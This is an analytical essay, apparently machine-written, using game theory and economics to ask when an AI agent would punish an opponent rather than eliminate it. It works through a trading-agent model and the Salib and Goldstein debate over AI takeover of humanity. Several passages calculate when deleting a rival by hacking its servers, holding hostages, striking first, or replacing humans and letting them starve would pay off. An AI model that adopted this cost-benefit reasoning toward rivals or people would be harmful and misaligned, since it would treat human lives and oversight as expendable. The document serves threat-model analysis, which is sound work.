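# Why an advanced AI agent might punish an opponent rather than eliminate it

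## What separates punishing an opponent from eliminating it?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. When another party gets in its way, a powerful enough agent can either hurt that party to make it behave differently or eliminate it. Strategists, economists and game theorists have studied this choice for decades in states, courts and firms. There is no established literature on how AI agents make it, so the theory has to come from those fields, and it may not hold for software.

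Suppose two AI trading agents, A and B, work for different companies on the same online exchange. They have agreed not to place fake orders, which are bids they plan to cancel once the price has moved. B then places a batch of them and makes money at A's expense. A could ignore this, or it could bargain, perhaps by offering B first pick of some contracts in return for better conduct. A could spend a week outbidding B for the stock B most needs, which would cost both of them money. A could get the exchange to suspend B's account for a month. Or A could remove B for good, through a lifetime ban or, if A can break into B's servers, by deleting B and its backups.

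An opponent is any agent whose actions obstruct the agent in question, whether another AI, a person, a company or a state. Here, B is A's opponent. An agent punishes an opponent by making it worse off because of something it did, while leaving it able to act afterwards. The week of outbidding is a clear case. The deletion is a clear case of elimination, which permanently removes an opponent's ability to act, whether by destruction, deletion or lasting exclusion.

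The month's suspension is harder to classify. B comes back, so it counts as punishment, but for that month it has the same effect as elimination. Or suppose the exchange permanently takes away B's permission to place large orders but still lets it place small ones. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, calls this kind of measure incapacitation, which prevents a class of harmful acts by barring a party from the activity that makes them possible. His examples are a court that voids a driver's licence and an authority that closes a restaurant for serving spoiled food. The driver can still do nearly everything else, while the restaurant can no longer operate at all. So whether losing one capability amounts to elimination depends on how much the opponent can do without it.

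Shavell also gives two reasons for distinguishing incapacitation from deterrence, and both help to classify the cases in between. Deterrence works only on a party that knows about the sanction and takes it into account, and only if the sanction can hurt that party (a fine does nothing to someone with no money). Incapacitation needs neither condition. It doesn't strictly need an offence either, because it is justified by expected future harm, and a past offence is only evidence of that. Deterrence does need an offence, because the threatened party has to believe that it will suffer if, and only if, it offends. This suggests that A isn't punishing B if it would have moved against B merely because it expected a fake order, even if B had never placed one.

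### Brute force and coercion

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), and most later work on threats builds on that distinction. Brute force takes or prevents something directly, whatever the opponent chooses, while coercion uses the threat of harm to influence that choice. Brute force has to overcome strength, and it can be used against weeds and floods as well as armies. Coercion needs an opponent with something to lose, because it works through wants and fears.

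Unlike brute force, which succeeds when it is used, the power to hurt succeeds best when held in reserve, because only harm still to come can change a decision. Biddle points out in *Coercion Theory* that a kidnapper who kills the hostage has removed the other side's reason to concede. Harm already done can help only as a sign that more may follow. The threat must also come with an assurance that the harm will stop, or never start, if the opponent complies. As Schelling wrote of a coercer's victim, "the prospect of certain death may stun him, but it gives him no choice."

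Coercion is worth this trouble because it can obtain things that force can't. In Schelling's example from unarmed combat, a few blows will disable a man, but then he has to be carried to jail. A painful hold that eases when he complies makes him walk there himself. In the trading case, deleting B stops its fake orders but can't get B to pay back what it took or help A spot the next cheat. For those, A needs B to be able to act and choose, and B's interests must be at least partly compatible with A's. Coercion can work when complying is less bad for B than the harm A can do, and when A gains more from B's compliance than from B's losses.

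Schelling remarked in 1966 that the threat of a collision will not work against an unmanned vehicle. That was reasonable at the time, but a vehicle driven by an AI agent might well respond to the threat if the agent gives weight to damage. Whether a threat can work against an AI therefore depends much more on whether the agent has something to lose and adjusts its choices to protect it than on whether it can feel pain.

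Coercion leaves the decision to the opponent. Biddle distinguishes deterrence, a threat meant to keep someone from starting something, from compellence, a threat meant to make someone do something. Biddle cites Alexander Downes's review of five empirical studies, in which compellence succeeded only about 35 percent of the time. Those cases were between states, where giving way in public is humiliating, and there is no particular reason to expect the same rate among trading programs. But with programs too, A has to know what B values, B has to understand what A wants, and B may still refuse.

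The distinction between punishment and elimination doesn't exactly match the one between coercion and brute force. Schelling's example is the American campaigns against the Comanches. Hunting them down to exterminate them was brute force, while killing some to make the others behave was coercion, though the deaths might have looked much the same. If A deletes B and makes sure that every other trader on the exchange hears why, it has used brute force on B and coercion on the rest.

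The same act can also affect different levels of an organisation differently. The bombs that fell on London in 1940 were meant to terrify Londoners, but Schelling argued that for Churchill's government they were mainly a source of inefficiency. Similarly, deleting B eliminates B but is a business loss for the company that owns it, which can deploy another agent and perhaps sue. Any claim that an agent "eliminated its opponent" should therefore specify which opponent.

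### The act and the motive

An observer can't tell why A is outbidding B just by watching it happen for a week. A may expect the losses to keep B honest, which would make this instrumental punishment, chosen because its effects serve A's other goals. Or A may value B's losses for their own sake. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. They count vengefulness, which is valuing harm to those who seem to have wronged the agent or broken a norm, as one form of spite. This is the retributive motive, and they explicitly distinguish it from a decision to punish for instrumental reasons.

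Retribution and deterrence can produce the same act, but they depend on different facts. Shavell represents retributive satisfaction as a function r(s, w), where s is the severity of the sanction and w the seriousness of the wrong. For any given w, satisfaction peaks at one fitting level of severity, s(w), which rises with w. The function leaves out the chance of catching the wrongdoer, which is central to deterrence because a rarely caught offence needs a heavier penalty to discourage it. In Shavell's example, deterrence might call for ten years in prison for a car thief because the police catch so few car thieves, while retribution would call for much less.

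This suggests a rough test for an AI agent. If A's penalties grow as B's cheating becomes harder to detect, A's punishment looks instrumental. If A keeps imposing losses when B is about to leave the exchange forever and no other trader will hear of it, the punishment looks retributive. The test is rough because A might be wrong about who is watching. Macé and colleagues say that good tests for spite still need to be developed. They also don't want to train punishment away altogether, because an agent that never punishes can't deter anyone.

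### What punishment can deter

*Specific deterrence* is the effect of punishment on the offender's own later behaviour. Punishment has this effect on a calculating offender only if it teaches the offender something. Shavell, who calls it individual deterrence, shows that a calculating offender who already knows the odds and the size of the penalty has no reason to change. For example, a driver who knows that speeding carries a 30 percent chance of a $100 ticket faces the same gamble after getting one.

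Suppose B thinks A catches either 10 percent or 50 percent of fake orders, and considers the two equally likely. B then expects a 30 percent chance of getting caught. Once A catches and punishes B, B should, by Bayes' rule, raise its probability that A catches 50 percent from 50 to about 83 percent (0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3). B's estimate of its chance of getting caught next time then rises to about 43 percent. Learning the size of the penalty could raise or lower B's estimate of how severe penalties are, since the penalty may be harsher or milder than B had feared.

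*General deterrence* is the effect of punishment on others who learn of it. Elimination can have this effect too, but it can't have a specific deterrent effect, because an eliminated opponent has no later behaviour to change.

*Marginal deterrence* is the incentive to stop at a lesser offence because a greater one brings a heavier punishment. Shavell traces the term to George Stigler, though Beccaria and Bentham had the idea in the eighteenth century. Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) treats expected punishment as roughly the probability of punishment times its size, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters like a certain $100 fine. Harsher punishment can therefore be a cheaper deterrent than hiring more police, but Stigler argues that it isn't always better, because offenders also choose how much to offend. If the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, the thief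 may as well take $5,000. If agent A deletes rivals over a single fake order, it creates the same problem, because once B has placed one, it has nothing further to lose by placing a thousand or by trying to delete A first.

### Repeated games and credible threats

If A and B met only once, punishing B would come too late to help A in its dealings with B. Game theorists model continuing relationships as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice every round. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gets T for cheating a partner who keeps the agreement, R if both keep it, P if both cheat, and S for keeping it while the other cheats. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep the agreement than if they both cheat.

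Repetition changes this because a player can base its later moves on what the other did earlier. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period later is worth now. At δ = 0.9, $100 next week is worth $90 today. Suppose fake orders earn B an extra $30 once, and A's response then costs B $10 in every later week. The present value of those losses is 10δ/(1 − δ). That is $90 at δ = 0.9, so B would lose by cheating, but only $10 at δ = 0.5, so B cheats. B breaks even at δ = 0.75.

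People do respond to this, but mostly after they gain experience. In experiments, the discount factor is usually the probability that the game continues for another round. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 human subjects and estimated first-round cooperation rates for one set of payoffs. Raising the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 increased predicted cooperation by about 13 percentage points in the subjects' first repeated game and by about 61 points in their fifteenth. They also stress that, in theory, both cooperation and cheating can be stable outcomes when players are patient enough, so a long future makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

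All of this assumes that A's threat is credible, meaning that B expects A to carry it out. B may doubt that, because outbidding B costs A money too, and once B has cheated, A might prefer to let it go. A has a reason to spend that money for the sake of later rounds if the two will trade for years, but not if the exchange closes on Friday, and B can work that out. A can make its threat credible with a commitment device, which is anything that makes an agent carry out a threat or promise that it would later prefer to drop. For instance, A might lodge a deposit that it forfeits if it fails to respond to a proven fake order. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2005), published when Schelling shared the economics prize with Robert Aumann, credits Schelling with explaining why worsening one's own options in this way can help, and Reinhard Selten with later formalizing the idea of credible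 threats.

### What the choice depends on

A's choice between punishing and eliminating B depends on the resources each response takes, the further harm B could do if it survives, and what A loses if a useful trading partner disappears. It also depends on the deterrent effect on B and on everyone who hears about the episode. A may also learn something about B from its reaction to a limited penalty that it would not learn by deleting B, and each response shows other traders something about A.

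Weighing punishment against elimination only makes sense for an agent that chooses actions by how well their expected consequences serve its goals. Deterrence also requires the opponent to notice the threat and care about it. Neither condition is guaranteed for an AI system. Macé and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent could pick up the habit of retaliating from human examples. Such an agent might punish B without comparing the consequences of its options.

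## When is punishment worth more to an agent than elimination?

If an agent does compare consequences, its choice between punishment and elimination depends mostly on a few quantities. The model below illustrates which of them matter and how they trade off. Its numbers are invented, because nobody has measured these quantities for AI agents.

In the earlier example of the two trading agents, B has placed fake orders. All amounts here are in thousands of dollars. Punishing B by outbidding it costs A c = 4. With probability q = 0.7, B complies from then on and is worth v = 2 a week to A as a trading partner. Otherwise B keeps cheating, which costs A h = 3 a week. An attempt to delete B instead costs K = 10 and succeeds with probability s = 0.9. If it fails, A suffers a one-off loss of L = 50 (perhaps because B's owner sues), and B stays hostile. Once deleted, B neither helps nor harms A.

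Let M stand for the present-value multiplier δ/(1 − δ), which is 9 at δ = 0.9. The two choices are then worth:

Punishing: −c + M[qv − (1 − q)h] = −4 + 9(1.4 − 0.9) = 0.5

Eliminating: −K − (1 − s)(L + Mh) = −10 − 0.1(50 + 27) = −17.7

If A does nothing and B cheats forever, A loses Mh = 27. Both responses beat that, but punishing is much the better one.

Suppose A finds a flaw in B's servers and can delete B at K = 1 with no risk of failure (s = 1). Elimination is now worth −1. Punishing is still worth 0.5, but that is only 1.5 more, and punishing is better only if q exceeds about 0.67. If B is also useless as a trading partner (v = 0), elimination is better at any q, because A would lose 4 by punishing B, even if B were certain to comply, and only 1 by deleting it.

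That last result depends on deletion using fewer resources than punishment. If deletion were certain to work but still used resources worth 10 to A, A would do better to punish a useless B whenever q exceeded about 0.78. So an agent can have a reason to spare an opponent it has no use for, simply because removing it takes a lot of resources.

### Keeping the option to eliminate

A doesn't have to settle on one response for good. It can punish B now and delete it a week later if B is still cheating. With cheap and certain deletion, this is worth

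−c + qMv − (1 − q)δ(h + K) = −4 + 12.6 − 0.3 × 0.9 × (3 + 1) = 7.52

which is far better than either response alone. The table gives the value of each policy to A, with q = 0.7 throughout.

| Situation | Punish only | Eliminate now | Punish, then eliminate if B still cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination costly and risky (K = 10, s = 0.9), v = 2 | 0.5 | −17.7 | 3.0 |
| Elimination cheap and certain (K = 1, s = 1), v = 2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 7.5 |
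| Elimination cheap and certain, v = 0 | −12.1 | −1.0 | −5.1 |

The improvement comes entirely from the 30 percent of cases in which B defies A. In those cases, an agent that can only punish faces losses worth 27, while one that can still delete B loses 3.6 in present value from one more week of cheating and the deletion itself.

Punishing first has what economists call option value, the worth of keeping a choice open. A can delete B after punishing it, but it can't punish B or trade with B after deleting it. By waiting a week, A finds out whether B will comply before deciding whether to delete it. With v = 2 and easy deletion, q now has to exceed only about 0.31 for A to start with punishment, compared with 0.67 when punishment was its only response. At q = 0.7, immediate deletion is better only if v is below about 0.65.

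Waiting has no such value if A already knows what B will do. If B is certain to defy A, the punishment is wasted, and if B is certain to comply, A never uses the option. By the same arithmetic, A should punish B again after a failure, instead of deleting it, as long as A still sees more than about a 31 percent chance that B will comply. How far A's estimate should fall after one refusal depends on why B refused. B may have misread the penalty, in which case a second try could well work, or its developers may have built it never to yield.

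Shutting down a software opponent can be reversible. If A shuts B down but stores a working copy, it can restart B later, which is impossible with a human opponent. On the definitions used here, this is suspension. A loses B's trade in the meantime but keeps most of the value of the option to resume it later.

### What makes a living opponent valuable

The answer therefore depends heavily on v. It has to be a net figure, equal to what B supplies minus the burden of keeping B around and minus what A could gain by taking B's resources, so v can be negative even for an opponent that does useful work.

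#### Trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the most detailed argument that trade can be worth more than elimination. It models humanity and an AI as two players with conflicting goals. Each can either attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If neither does, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single round both attack.

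Salib and Goldstein then let the two sides make small contracts that courts enforce, each worth 3 to each side. One trade earns far less than the 5,000 a side could get by attacking, but the two sides can keep trading, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than it could have by attacking. Salib and Goldstein want the law to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue.

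This calculation leaves out discounting, and the paper suggests that including it would generally just require more trades. That seems too simple, because at δ = 0.9, one trade per period forever is worth only 27 today, far short of 5,000. With one trade per period, δ would have to exceed about 0.9994. Software can trade very often, which would help, but at δ = 0.9 the two sides would need 186 trades in every period. The argument therefore holds only if the agents are very patient or the flow of trade is large compared with what an attacker could seize.

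Some evidence from human affairs suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite a literature review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence is about humans dealing with other humans, who need many of the same things and can't copy themselves, so it is weak evidence about a much more capable AI.

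Whoever makes the decision must also receive some of the value. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which went after wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Portugal needed its merchants, and foreigners grew reluctant to trade there, but the Inquisition kept the assets it seized and used them to find more victims. Similarly, A might delete B even if B were worth a great deal to the exchange as a whole, if A got none of the benefit.

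#### Labour

An opponent can be worth keeping for its work even if the agent is better at every task, because of comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 of billable time, so she does better to pay Betty, a slower accountant, $300. They also imagine an AI that only wants to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than people can, but any computing power it used to steer repair robots would be unavailable for the search. It might therefore offer humans something in exchange for the repairs, perhaps a vaccine formula that took it little effort to produce.

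An agent that wants labour may not have to pay for it, though. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone. Two countries trade only if both gain, because either could refuse, but horses never had that choice. If a stronger party can compel the work or take the land, the theory no longer implies that the weaker party benefits.

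This objection is stronger against the idea that the weaker side would prosper than against the idea that it would survive. An agent that compels labour needs living labourers, so it has reason to threaten them and little reason to kill them all. It also has to leave them better off than they would be if they fought. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which humans exploit an AI. The AI would get 1,000 by fighting back, so humans have to let it keep more than that. Humans would get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone, so they have to keep at least that much themselves. They can do both if exploitation brings in 5,000 in total, but not if it brings in 3,999. If a much stronger AI were in the humans' place, and people who resisted it could expect to get almost nothing, it could keep them working by leaving them very little.

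#### Knowledge

B may know things that A wants, such as where it moved the money or how it fooled the exchange's monitoring. Deleting B destroys that knowledge unless A has copied it first. If B is software, copying may be easy, and then the knowledge is no reason to keep B running. Copying is harder with people, because much of what an engineer or a negotiator knows is not written down. In either case, A has this reason to spare an opponent only until A gets the knowledge, unless the opponent keeps learning useful things.

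#### Use as a hostage

A might also keep B because somebody else wants it back. Like Biddle's kidnapper, A has leverage over B's owner only while B can still be saved. B's value as a hostage doesn't depend on its skills, so it can last even if A becomes vastly more capable than B. But the owner must have something to offer that A couldn't simply take.

The weaker side can also threaten to destroy resources the stronger side needs. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", an emergency system that would cripple production of the most advanced AI chips if an AI overthrew humanity. They compare it to a retreating army burning its own crops, except that people could do without these chips much more easily than without food. In the cost model, a dead hand raises the cost of elimination and leaves v unchanged. It works as long as the AI can't disable it and can't make or stockpile enough chips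 of its own.

### When one side is far stronger

In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, says she thinks humans don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or what they would give in return. She lists jobs that ants could do for people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving off crop pests and looking for leaks inside walls. She very roughly estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 of sugar a day. People could get hardly any of this work by force, since all they can take from ants is dirt and a few crumbs. AI systems can talk to people, so the obstacle wouldn't apply to trade between humans and a very advanced AI, which people often dismiss by comparing humans to ants.

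Grace concedes that ants can do many things that humans can't, whereas AI systems may eventually be able to do everything that humans can. But she argues that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. If people could tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you", both would gain.

If B gets out of the way, h falls to zero and A avoids the cost of removal, K. A therefore gains at most K from such a deal, which is small when elimination is easy. But a warning can also take little effort. With v = 0 and K = 1, a threat that lowers A's payoff by only 0.5 is better than immediate removal if B heeds it more than about 86 percent of the time. This assumes that A has no use for the space B occupies. If A wants the land or the electricity, B has nowhere harmless to go, and v is negative.

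The case against Grace's optimism is that a sufficiently capable AI could replace whatever humans supply. A commenter on the forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if AIs can do everything humans do with fewer physical resources, humans have a comparative advantage "only in theory". The commenter says it would make more sense to get rid of humans and use the resources that had sustained them to run more AIs. Another commenter replies that AIs perfectly substituting for humans is a very big "if".

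*On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to get the most output, but doesn't guarantee that anyone earns enough to live on. It gives the example of horses. People still keep them, largely for pleasure, but since 1890 their number has fallen by 40 percent worldwide and by 90 percent in Europe. A commenter on the LessWrong essay adds that using humans at all could leave an AI worse off, because of the checking, the delays and the lower quality, and compares this to a toddler offering to cook your dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The same commenter asks whether there would be enough jobs worth paying for to support everyone now alive. The question is fair, because an AI that needed ten million technicians would have no economic reason to keep the other eight billion people.

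Salib and Goldstein reply that trade with humans could become more valuable as an AI improves, because the better it is at its main task, the more it loses by doing anything else. They accept that AIs can copy themselves and so won't run short of time, but copies need chips and electricity. If chips are the scarcest resource, humans remain useful because they don't need chips to live. If energy is scarcest, humans compete with the AI for it, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would do better to take the power supply and let people starve.

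This makes human usefulness depend on a fairly specific bottleneck, which could change. Salib and Goldstein note that an AI short of energy might build fusion reactors and end up short of chips instead. But an AI short of chips could design repair robots that need very little computing power. The prime-number system would then lose little by maintaining its own servers, and it would no longer need humans to do that work. The argument gives good reasons to expect a period in which humans are worth keeping even though AIs outperform them, but much weaker reasons to expect that period to last.

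A large gap in power also changes what each side can expect from fighting. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has a 50 percent chance of winning, so each can expect 40 percent from fighting. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than that. If one side would win 99 percent of the time and war would destroy only 1 percent, that side can expect about 98 percent, and it won't accept a deal that leaves the other more than about 2 percent. Salib and Goldstein accept that neither the losses from war nor the gains from trade would restrain a powerful enough AI, but they argue that it would have to be extremely powerful, able to win quickly and with little loss to itself while leaving the world's resources intact.

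But an agent that can easily eliminate an opponent may still do better to punish it, because a very strong agent can usually punish more easily too, and a very weak opponent does it less harm. Suppose that c, K and h in the model all become ten times smaller. The value of v at which A should punish first then also falls tenfold, from about 0.65 to about 0.065. As the gap in strength widens, the danger from the opponent and the effort of removing it both shrink towards zero. The choice then depends on whether v is above or below zero, which means whether the agent gets more from the opponent than it could get from the opponent's resources. For humans facing a far stronger AI that doesn't care about them, the replacement view seems more likely in the long run, since people use a lot of land and energy. How soon that would happen is much harder to say.

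### What the model leaves out

The model ignores that other traders would see what A did to B and might treat A differently as a result. It also assumes that A knows all the probabilities, and that a B that defies A does nothing worse than place more fake orders. In reality, B could use the extra week to prepare an attack.

Salib and Goldstein assume that attacks aim at permanent removal because lesser attacks invite retaliation. An AI that killed only the chief executive trying to shut it down would face reprisals from many more people. Humans who disabled a hostile AI temporarily could expect it to come back and strike.

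Even a small amount of this danger can reverse the result. When v = 2 and B is easy to delete, punishing first is worth 8.52 more to A than deleting B at once, and B defies A in 30 percent of cases. Immediate deletion is therefore better if A can expect to lose more than about 28 to an attack in those cases. If A values its own survival at 1,000, a 3 percent chance that a defiant B destroys A is enough. If B might also pretend to comply while preparing an attack, an overall chance of less than 1 percent is enough. A gains most by waiting when B can't become much more dangerous in the meantime.

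q is a fixed number in the model, but B can work out what A is planning and respond to it. If B knows that A will delete it next week unless it stops cheating, B has a stronger reason to comply than a week of losses would give it. It also has a stronger reason to hide backups or attack A first. B's choice depends on whether it believes compliance will save it.

B may have good reason for doubt. Suppose both agents know that A will have no further use for B after the hundredth trade. With no future trade to lose, each will then attack if it gains by doing so. But if B expects an attack after the hundredth trade, it does better to attack just before then, and A, knowing this, does better to attack earlier still. The same reasoning carries back to the first trade. Salib and Goldstein therefore need a game with no fixed last round. Even then, mutual attack remains a stable outcome alongside mutual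 trade, since neither side wants to be still trading when the other attacks. They describe a similar problem when the weaker side is growing stronger. The side that is ahead now has a reason to attack while it still can, even if the other has done nothing yet.

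## Does punishing deter better than eliminating?

A threat deters an opponent if the threatened harm outweighs what the opponent would gain by offending. Elimination is usually the more severe threat, but a fairly mild punishment is often enough to deter.

Suppose the two trading agents, A and B, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. If B cheats while A keeps the agreement, B gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. A can respond by cheating for a few rounds and then returning to the agreement. B's best reply during those rounds is to keep cheating, so it gets 1 a round instead of 3. One round of punishment lowers B's payoff by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 in present value, which is too little to deter it, but two rounds lower it by 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42, which is enough.

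If A eliminates B instead, and B gets nothing from then on, B loses 3 a round forever, which is equivalent to losing 27 today. As long as A always notices cheating, this harsher penalty doesn't deter B any better, because two rounds of punishment already give B reason to behave. It can also leave A worse off. If B cheats anyway, perhaps because of a software bug, A loses 3.42 by punishing B for two rounds, but loses 27 in cooperation by eliminating B, unless another trader takes B's place.

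A can even gain by punishing B if B submits. Suppose A cheats for one round while B keeps the agreement, and both then go back to cooperating. In that round A gets 5 instead of 3 and B gets 0 instead of 3. B's discounted loss is 2.7, so a single round is enough to deter B from cheating. B has a reason to accept the punishment if refusing means it starts again the next round. Accepting is worth 27 to B (nothing now, then 3 a round), while cheating once more and accepting a round later is worth 1 + 0.9² × 30 = 25.3.

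Elimination becomes useful as a threat when A often fails to detect cheating. B then compares its gain of 2 from cheating with the loss it would suffer if caught, multiplied by the chance of detection. The table again uses the first kind of punishment, in which both sides cheat.

| Chance that A detects the cheating | Shortest punishment that deters B | B's expected loss from that punishment | B's expected loss from elimination |
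|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 rounds | 3.42 | 27 |
| 50% | 3 rounds | 2.44 | 13.5 |
| 25% | 6 rounds | 2.11 | 6.75 |
| 10% | none | at most 1.8 | 2.7 |

If A has only a 10 percent chance of detecting cheating, even the threat of endless mutual cheating doesn't deter B, but the threat of elimination does. Elimination also deters a more impatient B, meaning one with a lower discount factor. When A detects all cheating, two rounds of punishment deter B if its discount factor is at least about 0.62, while endless mutual cheating requires at least 0.5 and elimination at least 0.4. So if B will soon leave the exchange, or usually gets away with cheating, elimination may be the only threat that works.

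False accusations weaken the threat. Suppose A has a 5 percent chance each round of wrongly concluding that an honest B has cheated and deleting it. B's loss from cheating then falls from 27 to about 17.7, because honesty no longer protects it for long. Stigler similarly argued that convicting innocent people encourages crime.

### How many punishers a group needs

A may not be the only agent willing to punish B. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) works out how many punishers a group needs. It imagines a designer whose robots share a warehouse with robots built by other people. The designer's robots follow rules, such as returning every tool to its place, but then somebody builds a robot that ignores the rules to save time. Brafman and Tennenholtz propose permanently programming some of the law-abiding robots to punish violators, and making sure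 everybody knows it. If the threat is strong enough, other designers will build robots that obey, and the punishers will never have to act.

In the main example, robots meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both obey and −5 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 10 and its partner gets −10. Compared with obeying, a cheater therefore gains 8 against an ordinary law-abiding robot and loses 7 against a punisher. Cheating becomes unprofitable when there are more than eight punishers for every seven ordinary law-abiding robots, which means punishers make up just over 53 percent of the group.

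Their general condition is easiest to see when both players have the same options. Let *f* be the share of punishers among the agents that a cheater might meet, *b* the most it can get from an agent that doesn't punish, *m* the lowest payoff that a punisher can hold it to, and *e* what it would get by obeying. Punishment works if

(1 − *f*)*b* + *fm* < *e*

To find *m*, Brafman and Tennenholtz treat the encounter as a game in which the punisher cares only about lowering the cheater's payoff. If *m* is at least as high as *e*, no number of punishers is enough. This could happen if B did just as well trading alone as by keeping the agreement, since A would then have nothing to withhold.

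The lower *m* is, the fewer punishers the group needs. If punishers could hold a cheater to −20 instead of −5, about 27 percent would be enough. A group with few punishers therefore has a reason to use harsh penalties, possibly including removal.

The calculation assumes that the opponent understands the threat in advance. Brafman and Tennenholtz also consider a "student" that doesn't know the payoffs and learns only from the results of its own actions. A "teacher" can't train it to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by making the same move every time, because the student earns more by cheating whichever move the teacher makes. The teacher has to respond to what the student does, and the student has to survive long enough to learn from the response. Deleting such an agent after its first offence would teach it nothing, although its developers might train the next version differently.

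### Rivals who are watching

A may care less about B than about the other traders who see how it treats B. Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox raises a difficulty for the seemingly obvious idea that a harsh response now would discourage them later.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) models a chain store that faces a series of potential rivals, one at a time. If a rival stays out, it gets 0 and the chain gets more than 1. If the rival enters and the chain accepts it, the rival gets *b*, a number between 0 and 1, and the chain gets 0. If the chain fights, for example by cutting prices, the rival gets *b* − 1 and the chain gets −1.

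The chain won't fight the last rival, because fighting loses money and there are no later rivals to deter. The last rival knows this and enters. As with two agents that know which trade will be their last, the same reasoning then applies to each earlier rival, back to the first, so every rival enters and the chain never fights. This is a paradox because most people would expect a chain with many markets to defend to fight early and scare off the rest.

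Kreps and Wilson resolved it by supposing that the rivals see a small chance, *p*, that the chain is a committed fighter, one that prefers fighting to accepting a rival. An ordinary chain then has a reason to imitate a committed fighter, because accepting even one rival would reveal that it isn't one, and every later rival would enter. When *n* rivals have yet to decide, the next one stays out if *p* is greater than *bⁿ*.

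With *b* = 0.5 and *p* = 1 percent, rivals stay out as long as at least seven of them remain, because 0.5⁷ is about 0.8 percent, which is less than *p*. The seventh-to-last rival sees a 64 percent chance of a fight, so entering is worth 0.5 − 0.64 = −0.14 to it. The sixth-to-last sees only a 32 percent chance and enters. If the chain fights it, rivals raise their estimate that the chain is a committed fighter from 1 percent to about 3.1 percent, and the next rival is indifferent between entering and staying out. If *p* is only 0.1 percent, about ten remaining rivals are enough to deter entry.

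The result is the same if a single rival has repeated chances to enter, so A could build such a reputation with B alone. According to Kreps and Wilson, the bluff can survive even when every rival knows the chain is an ordinary one, as long as they aren't sure the others know it too. AI agents might be able to remove this doubt by showing one another their code, and then an ordinary agent could no longer bluff.

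Reputation can also make conflicts worse. In a second model by Kreps and Wilson, the chain is also unsure about the rival. The rival might be a type that profits from entering even if the chain fights, and an ordinary rival can pretend to be one. Both sides may then keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give in first. If B also wants to look tough, A's limited punishment could start a long feud that eliminating B would have prevented.

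None of this gives A a reason to prefer punishment, because deleting B sets an example too. A harsher response deters more, and needs less doubt to do so. Suppose that entering unopposed is still worth 0.5 to a rival, but it now loses 2 in a fight instead of 0.5. Rescaling the payoffs to fit the model gives *b* = 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, so at *p* = 1 percent, three remaining rivals are enough instead of seven. This assumes that the chain loses no more from the harsher response than from the milder one.

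In business, a rival is often hard to eliminate. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) discuss the objection that predatory price-cutting is expensive and unlikely to drive a rival out. A firm may still have reason to do it for the sake of its reputation, since a price war that leaves one rival in business can frighten off others. So an agent can benefit from punishing an opponent that it can't easily eliminate. If it can eliminate the opponent easily, reputation alone gives it no reason to spare the opponent.

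### Leaving the opponent a reason to stop

The best argument for limited punishment is marginal deterrence. In another of Stigler's examples, the law executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, so the penalty gives them no added reason to stop short of murder.

In the trading example, suppose B can make 15 from a small batch of fake orders or 20 from a large one. A detects either half the time, and B's future on the exchange is worth 27 to it. If A deletes B for either offence, B's expected loss is 13.5 in both cases. B's expected net gain is then 1.5 from the small batch and 6.5 from the large one, so it places the large one. If A instead imposes a loss of 10 for the small batch and keeps deletion for the large one, B's expected net gain from the small batch rises to 10. The large one is still worth 6.5, so B chooses the small one.

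The milder penalty fails to deter some traders that the threat of deletion would have stopped. Another trader that could make only 8 from a small batch would now place it, because its expected loss is only 5. Whether A should punish small offences more lightly therefore depends on how many traders are like B and how much more harm large batches do than small ones.

*Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) studies this trade-off formally. It assumes that the authorities monitor all levels of an activity equally but can prosecute and punish them differently. It finds that, for the less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should be legal. The paper considers what is best for society, whereas A would count only the harm to itself. But A could still have reason to leave a single, trivial fake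 order unpunished, so that B has more to lose by doing something worse.

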